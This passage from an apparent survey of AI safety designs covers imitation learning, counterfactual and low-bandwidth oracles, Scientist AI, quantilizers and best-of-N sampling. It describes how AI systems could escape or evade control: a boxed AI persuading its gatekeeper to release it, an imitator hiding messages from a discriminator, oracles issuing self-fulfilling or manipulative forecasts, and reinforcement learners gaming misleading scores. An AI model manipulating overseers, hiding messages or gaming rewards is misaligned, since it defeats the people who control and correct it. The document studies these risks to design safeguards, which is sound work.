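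With a 1% error rate, the imitator's extra cost over 10 steps is at most 1, out of a possible 10. Over 50 steps the limit is 25 out of 50. Over 100 steps it is 100, the worst possible total, so the bound rules nothing out.

One factor of T comes from the chance of an early mistake and the other from its consequences. An imitator that always goes wrong on the first of 100 steps, but would be perfect on the other 99, has an average error rate of 1%. If it never recovers from that first mistake, it incurs the maximum loss at every step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a milder example, by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Its error rate is 1% when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous answer, Kääriäinen's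 formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items.

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The program performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The engineers add these labels to the earlier data and retrain the program on everything.
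4. They repeat the last two steps many times and keep the version that performs best in fresh trials.

The program now learns from situations its own mistakes have produced. The extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures error over those situations. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most about 1 plus the constant.

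Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. Ordinary copying of a human player didn't improve with more data, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. A kart trained with an earlier method of theirs still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training, while one trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.* the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A program that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position missing from its examples, but one trained with DAgger learned to get out.

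In both games the player could usually recover, so u was small. Where a wrong action can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. Safety writers worry most about these irreversible mistakes. Christiano's counterfactual oversight also collects its labels from situations the system gets into, and has the same weakness.

Cohen, Hutter and others later addressed the same gap in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They argue that a predictor that is unsure what a human would do in an unfamiliar situation has to assign some probability to actions the human would never take. They propose instead an imitator that asks the human for help when it is uncertain.

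### Meeting halfway

Christiano proposed solving the block-stacking problem by having the human adapt as well. In Arbital's copy of *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is an AI system learning a task, and Eva is another AI system that acts as an evaluator.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which attempt is whose. If she is right, she scores 1 and Arthur scores −1. If she is wrong, she scores −1 and Arthur scores 1. Arthur's only aim is to be mistaken for Hugh. Hugh must complete the task every time, but otherwise tries to make his attempts look like Arthur's. Nobody has to define success formally, as long as Eva can learn to tell success from failure.

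In the block-stacking game, Hugh might start by stacking the blocks in 3 seconds, which Arthur cannot do. Eva learns that fast stackers are human, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Eva can still identify Arthur if it lets the pile collapse, because Hugh always succeeds, but can only guess if Arthur stacks the blocks slowly. Arthur therefore learns to stack slowly, which plain imitation would not have taught it.

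The game reaches equilibrium when one of the players is stuck. Either Eva can't tell the two apart, or Hugh can't do the task in any way that looks like Arthur's, or Arthur can't do anything that looks like Hugh's. Christiano called the abilities that Arthur can gain in this way the "intersection" of Arthur and Hugh. To define it, he considered every way of achieving the task and asked whether Eva could learn to sort them into two sets, H and A, such that

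- Hugh cannot learn to achieve the task by any means in A, and
- Arthur cannot learn to achieve it by any means in H.

If Eva can't, the intersection can achieve the task. Putting fast stacking in H and slow stacking in A doesn't meet these conditions, because Hugh can learn to stack slowly. But suppose the task is to cross a room, and Hugh can only walk while Arthur can only crawl. Then putting walking in H and crawling in A does meet the conditions, and the intersection can't cross the room, although Hugh and Arthur each can alone.

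The game builds on two existing methods. One is the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In it, one network generates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Arthur corresponds to the generating network, Eva to the judging network and Hugh to the real examples, except that Hugh also adjusts his behavior to make it easier to copy.

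The other method is apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes the match between the two as almost perfect. One program searches for a weighted sum of given features that separates the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried so far. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that scores well on that sum, and the two steps repeat. Abbeel and Ng called the sum a reward function, but like Eva, it is used to distinguish the learner from the expert. They assumed that the learner could optimize any such sum as well as the expert.

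Christiano used a video game to show what can happen when this assumption fails. The human sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The program may settle on the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score without stars. In Christiano's version, the human inspects the rule, stops collecting stars, and plays for the highest score he can get without them.

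He argued that the game was unlikely to lead to a carefully engineered catastrophe, because neither machine optimizes for any effect on the world. Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. Catastrophic behavior would also reveal that Arthur was not Hugh, provided that Eva could recognize a catastrophe.

Cohen thought the scheme looked like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. Judging by the blocks example, it can be better than imitation, but Hugh has to do more work. He must understand Eva's rule well enough to get around it. He could read the weights when the rule was a simple sum, but he can't read a neural network's rule that way. Christiano suggested that Eva could explain its judgements, or that Hugh could learn by trial and error with help from AI assistants. Bootstrapping would then have to raise Arthur from the intersection to its full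 abilities, and Christiano was less sure of this step than he was for approval-directed agents. He also conceded that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the goal directly, which may make imitators less competitive.

### Robust human imitation

Taylor and colleagues proposed "robust human imitation" as a research topic. They wanted an objective that a program could measure and that would always give a system a higher score for imitating a trusted human better. They warned that a careless definition might reward a system for performing brain surgery on the human to find out what he would have done.

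Their test case was the program that answers questions as a particular person would. They asked how to train it with a statistical guarantee that it would eventually give good answers reliably. They sought guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after a certain period, so an error rate of 1% would not have been enough.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind Abbeel and Ng's method, had already matched human performance at flying model helicopters. But it infers a goal from what people do and assumes they pursue it well. Taylor and colleagues doubted the technique would scale safely, because people are often irrational or ill-informed. They considered two other approaches.

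One was adversarial training, in which a second system tries to tell the imitator's answers from the human's. They pointed out that if the second system understands grammar but not content, the imitator will learn only to write grammatical answers. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example of a difference the second system can detect and one it might miss. If humans always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the second system can check the grids, so the designers will know that the imitation is poor. But if humans always send ordinary photographs of cat drawings and the imitator hides messages in its photographs, the imitator will pass as human unless the second system can detect the messages.

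In the other approach, which the article calls "retrodiction", the imitator produces a probability distribution over possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. The imitator no longer gains by hiding messages in photographs, because any probability it gives to photographs with hidden messages leaves less for the photographs that people really take. However, a low score is hard to interpret, because the imitator may be poor or the human may be unpredictable.

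The probability can also be hard to calculate. Suppose a person picks two large prime numbers at random and writes down their product. A program can easily imitate this by doing the same. But to show that it was likely to produce the particular number the person wrote, it would have to find the two primes, which no known method can do quickly for large numbers. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar limit in variational autoencoders, a kind of neural network that learns to generate examples like those in its training data. These can efficiently imitate a human only with "reversible" algorithms, and nobody knew which tasks such algorithms could do.

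Both approaches require the system to copy everything about a person, including habits that don't matter. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* considers scoring the system on only some aspects of the person's behavior. For example, if the human's answers are numbers, a system could learn their average and spread, then draw its own answers from a bell curve with the same two values. Designers could also add such a score to an ordinary prediction score, weighting the two according to what they care about.

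The article doesn't claim that this is safe, because a system may act dangerously in the ways it differs from the human. For example, scoring the block-stacking robot only on whether the pile stood, and not on speed, would teach it to stack slowly, as its user wants. But it would also give the robot a goal without any reason to reach it the way she would.

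## Counterfactual oracles: predictors that gain nothing by influencing their readers

Unlike an imitator, an oracle takes no action itself, so it could know far more than its users and still leave them to decide what to do with its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles as a way to control a superintelligent system in *Thinking Inside the Box*, and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design.

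### Why a question-answerer looked safer than an agent

A machine with no moving parts and no network connection cannot build anything, and its keepers can add as many barriers as they like. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggested a Faraday cage ringed with explosives inside a concrete bunker. His main argument was that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each have to give an autonomous AI most of their own values before they considered it safe, and those values conflict with other groups' values and are long to describe. If the same groups each built a safe oracle, they would all want a machine that stayed in its box and answered accurately. Armstrong concluded that a safe oracle was "strictly easier" to achieve than a safe autonomous AI.

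Armstrong did not think a box was enough, because people read the answers. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in five informal experiments, in which another person acted as gatekeeper and earned $10 for refusing to let him out. He talked his way out in three of them. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded by argument alone. Armstrong also warned that training by human feedback would teach an oracle which replies bring reward, and so how to manipulate the people who give it. Rewarding only accuracy does not rule this out, because an accuracy score can reward manipulation too.

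### A forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose a widely trusted oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. Without a forecast, the bank has a 5% chance of failing. Depositors ignore any forecast below 20%, but a forecast of 20% or more makes them rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing.

The designers score each forecast by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, so a lower score is better.

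| Published forecast | Chance of failure once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Two forecasts of the bank's probability of failure, 5% and 99%, would each prove accurate once published. The 99% forecast would ruin the bank, but it would also get the better score, because the outcome would be closer to certain and so easier to predict. An oracle that searched for the best score would therefore publish 99%, even if it had no wish to harm anyone.

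A public prediction can cause or prevent the event it predicts. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this problem to a debate among social scientists, from the 1920s to the 1950s, about whether anyone can predict social events. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that there is a forecast that stays true after publication if the public's reaction varies continuously with the forecast. Their proofs don't establish how many such forecasts exist.

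That weakens Armstrong's argument from values. Groups that agree that an oracle should be accurate may still disagree about which accurate forecast it should publish, because the choice determines whether the bank survives. Rubi and Johannes make this point in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* about a trusted oracle that forecasts stock prices. If its designers ask it to pick whichever forecast is better for humanity, they face the same problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

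Rubi and Johannes think, however, that training may produce a simpler oracle that reports whatever probabilities it has estimated, without searching for the best score. Such a system would have no preference for 99% over 5%, but it would still have to arrive at one of them, and nobody would have decided which.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In 2013 Armstrong mentioned, without working it out, that designers might make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) gave the abstract of a draft called *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which included a design called the "Counterfactually Unread Agent". Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke developed this design into the counterfactual oracle.

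Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about the machine. Its intelligence has no limit, at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position gives the answer that frees it. If its keepers always switch it off before anyone reads the answer, it gains nothing by manipulating them, but it has no reason to answer well either. The design therefore keeps the early shutdown and adds rare occasions on which accuracy pays:

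1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability, say 1%. Call this event E.
3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system keeps a hidden record, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

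The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, *o*),

where I_E is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and S measures accuracy. S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke build such rules from any smooth curve *g* that bends upwards everywhere:

S(F, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (F − *o*) × *g*′(*o*),

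where *g*′ is the slope of the curve.

The oracle's expected score is highest when it answers honestly, with *o* = *m*, where *m* = E(F | E) is the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. The expected score after an erasure is *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*), which is the height at *m* of the tangent to *g* at *o*. Because *g* bends upwards, it lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. The expected score therefore cannot exceed *g*(*m*), and it equals *g*(*m*) only when *o* = *m*. When *g*(*o*) = *o*², the rule amounts to the squared error used for the bank.

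The argument requires *m* to stay the same whatever the oracle answers, which it does because an answer that nobody reads cannot change the outcome. The ordinary oracle could move the bank's risk from 5% to 99%, and so could influence the outcome it had to predict.

For the bank, the counterfactual oracle's expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.0475 = 0.000475 if it answers 5%, and about 0.0093, nearly twenty times as much, if it answers 99%. So it answers 5%, the depositors stay calm, and the bank carries on. The oracle would gain nothing by persuading its readers to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever they read its answer.

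Christiano's counterfactual oversight uses the same random selection, but there a person rates the decision, whereas here the event itself settles the score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If the public reads it, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the oracle forecasts 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on the erased forecasts alone. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it still forecast 6 for a company that then made 7.8. An oracle that learned to be accurate about published forecasts would forecast 10.5, which comes true once published, and would raise the company's profit by 75%.

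The method works only for questions whose answers a machine can check afterwards. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no incentive to answer accurately. People must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first could predict this and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow, because at an erasure rate of 1% it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored ones, although one erasure can cover several forecasts.

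### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits which answers the oracle can give, but lets people read every answer it gives. The designers list the allowed answers, leaving out any likely to lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general use, they estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only shorter messages. If K is 6 bits, the oracle may use 5, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K.

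Because people see every answer, they can reward the oracle for things that no automated system could measure. For example, if the oracle picks the most promising research project from a list, people can fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out.

But even a short answer can make itself true. An oracle needs only 5 bits to say which of 32 banks will fail first, and its answer could start a run on that bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

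The limit also fails when people combine answers. Two oracles that each supply 5 bits can together deliver any of 1,024 messages, and each might contribute half of a dangerous one. To prevent this, people must check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second. A single oracle that answers many questions poses the same risk, so its reward must depend only on the current answer.

### The limits of an unread answer

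Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads its forecast is not in a world where nobody read it. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the oracle puts a bank's risk of failure at 60%, and the regulator responds with a loan that saves it. The forecast did not describe what happened, but it was the one the regulator needed. A founder who wants to know how her company will do after investors read the forecast instead learns how it would do if nobody read it.

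Heitzig's own example is a start-up for which announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would make that figure come true. He sees no harm in influencing readers, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers, but he is concerned that the oracle can choose among the three figures. He proposes that it report a set of values chosen by a fixed rule. The rule picks the smallest set that consists of exactly the outcomes that would follow from announcing each part of it or from announcing nothing. If the answer has to be an interval, and people react to a range much as they would to some figure within it, the interval runs from the outcome with no announcement to the figure approached by repeatedly announcing the latest outcome. For the company that would have made 6, the outcomes go 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5".

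The rule's result depends heavily on its starting point. In Heitzig's calculation, that is the start-up's 40% chance without an announcement, and the resulting set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. He offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but it yields the whole range from 10% to 90%, which would be little help to the founder.

Counterfactual oracles can also affect one another. Suppose two newspapers each publish their own oracle's forecast for the bank. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer, but depositors would still read the other newspaper. If the other oracle reports 99%, depositors withdraw their money anyway, so 99% is accurate for both. If the other reports 5%, 5% is accurate for both. The forecasts are again self-fulfilling, although neither oracle gains anything by influencing its readers. Rubi and Johannes describe the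 same thing happening if OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. A single owner could erase all its oracles' answers together, but rivals would have to agree to do so.

The proof also assumes that the oracle values nothing except its reward for the current question. An oracle that valued accuracy over all the questions it would ever answer might skew a published answer to bring in many easy questions. If it wanted to minimize its total error, it might try to stop people asking questions at all. Rubi and Johannes point out that such policies can fit the training data as well as a harmless policy does. They thought it plausible that training would produce the harmless policy by default, but knew of no way to guarantee or test for it. There is a separate dispute about whether training for prediction produces wider goals at all.

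Even an oracle with the right motives might produce a harmful message by chance, especially early in training. The counterfactual design removes the reward for finding such a message but does not block it, so a cautious designer might also limit the length of answers. The automated judge must also be secure against tampering, because it alone decides the reward after an erasure.

### Which imagined world is safe

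Christiano asked whether the oracle needed a reward at all, or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that it would. The predictor receives a history *h* of observations and its own earlier forecasts. Whenever the device erases a forecast, the designers add a marker *e* to the history. For each new forecast, the predictor estimates the next observation as if *e* had just appeared. If no information leaks out, then for any two forecasts *p* and *p*′,

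P(next observation | *h*, *e*, *p*) = P(next observation | *h*, *e*, *p*′),

so the forecast cannot affect what it describes.

The designers can also ask for a forecast without the marker, and Armstrong suggested using the gap between the two forecasts to gauge how manipulative a prediction might be. If the ordinary forecast for the bank is 99% and the one with the marker is 5%, the gap is a warning that the ordinary forecast may be manipulative. A gap of zero is less informative, because the ordinary predictor might have given 5% when a forecast of 99% would also have proved accurate.

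Rubi and Johannes hold that an oracle that forecasts a different world is safe only if it is also consequence-blind, meaning that it chooses its forecasts without regard to their effects. For example, someone arguing about whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight knows that both are fictional, but may still pick the answer that will impress his friends. Rubi and Johannes also compared several worlds that an oracle might forecast.

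| World that the oracle forecasts | How designers could arrange it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads this answer | Erase some answers at random and train only on those | People ask the question again, or read another oracle's answer |
| This oracle does not exist | No known method | People in that world would build another oracle and ask it instead |
| No oracle exists or could exist | No known method | The world is so unlike ours that some forecasts would be of little use |
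| A simple program with fixed answers replaces the oracle | Specify the program, which may be easy | The oracle might influence the choice of program |

One analysis concluded that several oracles can avoid self-fulfilling forecasts only if they predict what would happen in a world where no oracle can exist. That is also one of the worlds that nobody knows how to train an oracle to make predictions about.

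### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal case that the system's central part, the Predictor, is safe.

The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context and a fixed body of data. Before training, software marks each item in the data as either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a claim that somebody made. For example, a Flat Earth Society statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards is recorded as something the society said in 2025. This lets the Predictor estimate whether a claim is true, whereas a system that only imitates text learns what people would write.

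Like a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor gains nothing from the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, which means developers train on the fixed data alone and may not reward, penalize or select any version for what happens after people read its answers. They may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release.

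Armstrong and O'Rourke started with an oracle that already wanted to escape and designed it so that it would gain nothing by escaping. Bengio and colleagues credit earlier work on oracles, but they want to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

They also let the Predictor model a world in which people read its answer. It treats each possible answer as an outside intervention and forecasts what would follow. For the bank, it would estimate a 5% risk of failure if people read "5%", and a 99% risk if they read "99%". Separate code called the Scaffold then chooses which answer to release, using written criteria that people can audit. One possible criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted harm, in this case "5%". The Scaffold can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

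Someone must therefore decide what counts as harm. The counterfactual oracle avoids this question by describing a world without its answer. Heitzig suggests using his smallest-set rule to make the Scaffold's choice, since the rule leaves nothing to decide case by case, but he notes that it gives a set and the Scaffold releases a single answer.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then

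P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, so the case rests on arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large ones, and a random system is unlikely to produce either. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful effects, although it might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

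The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their guarantee applies to a single Predictor, and they leave to future work whether it holds when several interact, as the two newspapers' oracles do.

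## Quantilizers: choosing at random among a human's better options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve a goal, then picks one at random from the top few per cent. Unlike an oracle, which leaves every decision to its readers, a quantilizer acts on its own. An imitator does about as well as the person it copies, but a quantilizer is designed to do better while departing from that person's habits only to a limited degree.

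### The rule

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, a utility function U and a number q between 0 and 1. It lists the actions from the highest expected utility to the lowest and works down the list until the actions it has covered have a total probability of q under γ. It then chooses among those actions in proportion to their base probabilities:

Q(*a*) = γ(*a*) / q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for actions below it.

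If an action straddles the boundary, it gets whatever probability is left over.

Dora's usual choices can serve as the base distribution, and the first row of the table below gives their probabilities. Of these, the fund has the highest expected balance, followed by the fixed-term account and then the savings account. At q = 0.5, the top 50 percentage points consist of 13 from the fund, 2 from the fixed-term account and 35 from the savings account.

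| q | Savings account | Fixed-term account | Stock fund | Cancel the insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 4% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates Dora, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions Dora might take.

A program that has learned about Dora from her records will rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives cancelling the insurance a probability of 1 in 10,000. Cancelling is predicted to leave the highest balance, so it ranks first, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cancels with probability 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1 in 100. A maximizer would cancel every time, and so would a quantilizer with q = 0.0001.

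### The limit on harm

By construction, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does and that the designers left out of the goal, where *c* is never negative. Multiplying Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / q by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. If 1 in 10,000 plans from the base distribution is disastrous and q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100.

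That figure is for the worst case, in which every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%. If disasters were spread evenly through the ranking, the chance would stay at 1 in 10,000. But safety writers had reason to plan for the worst case, since a plan like cancelling the insurance ranks high because the goal omits what is wrong with it.

Taylor also showed that no other rule does better under the same limit. Her short proof appeared in a forum post, which LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* dates to 28 September 2015. Suppose the designers know nothing about the harm, and require the system's expected harm to stay within 1/q times the base distribution's whatever the harm turns out to be. All the harm might come from a single action, so the system must keep each action's probability within 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, the system gets the most utility by acting as a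 quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A designer might instead subtract a penalty from the score of each unusual action and take the action with the highest total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that this gives no such guarantee. When there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, so a system that always picks one of them multiplies that action's probability enormously. If that action is harmful, there is no limit on the damage.

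Picking at random also helps with an old objection to satisficers, systems that accept any action above some threshold of utility. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that would certainly meet the threshold. A quantilizer probably won't do this if people rarely do, although it can be up to 1/q times as likely to do it as they are.

### Ten choices in a row

The limit applies to one decision. A system that makes ten separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of choices ten billion times as likely. Suppose typing a certain ten-digit code would be disastrous. Someone pressing digit keys at random would type it once in ten billion attempts on average. If the correct digit scored best at every step, a system that quantilized each keystroke would type the code every time, even though each correct digit became only ten times as likely.

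Taylor gave the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. In any given minute, the trading program can at most double the probability of either trade, but its million choices together could produce the code of a dangerous AI.

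The designers could quantilize the whole sequence at once, which restores the limit of 1/q but lowers performance somewhat. Suppose a player's score in a game is whatever number they name between 0 and 1, and the base distribution is uniform. If a system plays twice and quantilizes each round at q = 1/8, it names numbers above 0.875 and scores 1.875 in total on average. If it quantilizes the pair at q = 1/8, it chooses among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and scores about 1.67 on average. But if all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875, choosing separately makes such pairs 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, while choosing jointly makes them only 8 times as likely.

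None of this matters if the harms of separate decisions simply add up, because the total over any number of them is then still at most 1/q times the base distribution's. A later method called quantilal control builds on this assumption. It covers tasks in which each action changes the situation for the next, and it treats the unknown harm as a penalty on individual steps. The best rule can then depend on the current situation alone, and a computer can find it in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. But the method doesn't protect against the trades that spell out a program, because that harm doesn't belong to any one step.

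### Where the base distribution comes from

A hundredfold increase in risk may be acceptable only if the risk was small to begin with, so the base distribution has to be very safe. Giving equal probability to everything the machine could do is a poor choice, because the quantilizer then behaves much like a maximizer. If Dora's four options each had a base probability of 25%, cancelling the insurance would fill the top quarter of the ranking, and a quantilizer with any q up to 0.25 would cancel every time.

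A quantilizer may have little room to improve on the person it copies. If Dora is so regular that a good predictor gives the savings account a probability of 99.99%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still chooses it at least 99% of the time. MIRI also acknowledged that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. People's everyday choices may have large and distant effects, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer could multiply the bad effects without multiplying the good ones.

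A small amount of selection also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. Given a rich enough set of strategies, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 does roughly as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only 10 bits. The low-bandwidth oracle has a similar restriction, so anyone who doubts that a few bits can be both useful and safe has reason to doubt the quantilizer too.

### When to use one

Carey worked out when a quantilizer is better than an imitator or a maximizer. He split a system's true performance into the explicit score U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit part I, which they didn't. He assumed that people's demonstrations were decent, meaning that I averages at least −*k* over the actions they take. The best rule then depends on how far the score can be wrong and in which direction.

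| What the designers can assume about I | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, so the score may overrate an action but never underrates it | Quantilizer | The average score of its actions, minus *k*/q |
| Never below −*c*, so the score overrates an action by at most *c* | Maximizer or imitator | The highest score minus *c*, or the demonstrators' average score minus *k* |
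| No limit in either direction | Imitator | The demonstrators' average score minus *k* |

Even under the assumption that favours a quantilizer, q must be chosen carefully. Suppose Dora's publicity plans earn £1,000 on average according to the score, while her top 10% earn £1,800 and her top 1% earn £2,200. Suppose her plans also do an average of £50 of harm that the score misses. An imitator then earns £950 on average after the harm is subtracted. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times the average harm, or £500, so it earns at least £1,300 on average. With q = 0.01, the harm could be 100 times the average, or £5,000, so the quantilizer could lose as much as £2,800 on average.

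Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. A car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel without falling. A pinball program earned the usual points, but could also trap the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. In all three tasks, a system trained by reinforcement learning maximized the score by gaming it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

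The quantilizers learned to copy the best-scoring human games, and they outperformed the maximizer every time. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

In a LessWrong post dated 5 February 2019, Carey wrote that the bottom row of the table best describes a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions could have enormous effects of either kind. In that row, only imitation has a guarantee. He thought it was an open question whether the top row was realistic for any important task.

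### Best-of-N sampling

Language models made the idea easy to try because they are trained to predict human-written text, so they can supply a base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a model how a good person would accomplish a task, sampling many answers and returning the best. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, is now common. A reward model, which is a second program trained to predict which answers people would prefer, usually does the scoring.

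Best-of-N is closely related to the quantilizer. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's base probability. So no answer becomes more than N times as likely, and N corresponds to 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × *u*^(N−1), where *u* is the share of the base model's answers that score below it. This factor is N for the highest-scoring answer and decreases smoothly for lower-scoring ones.

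Best-of-N sampling with N = 10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can each make an answer at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The quantilizer always chooses from the top 10% of answers, while best-of-N does so about 65% of the time. But best-of-N doesn't require knowing where the top 10% begins.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that ten bits of selection require about a thousand samples, and that the same computing power might be better spent on a larger model. Selection also favors answers that the base model rarely gives, so a search for the work of an exceptional biologist may turn up the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

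Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how accuracy changes as N grows. A small language model answered questions from three benchmarks, and a reward model chose among up to 512 attempts at each. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They also tested a penalty they call caution. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. When it fails, the answer is probably unusual and the reward model less reliable, so the system lowers the answer's score.

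| Benchmark | How the system chose | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Reward model and caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
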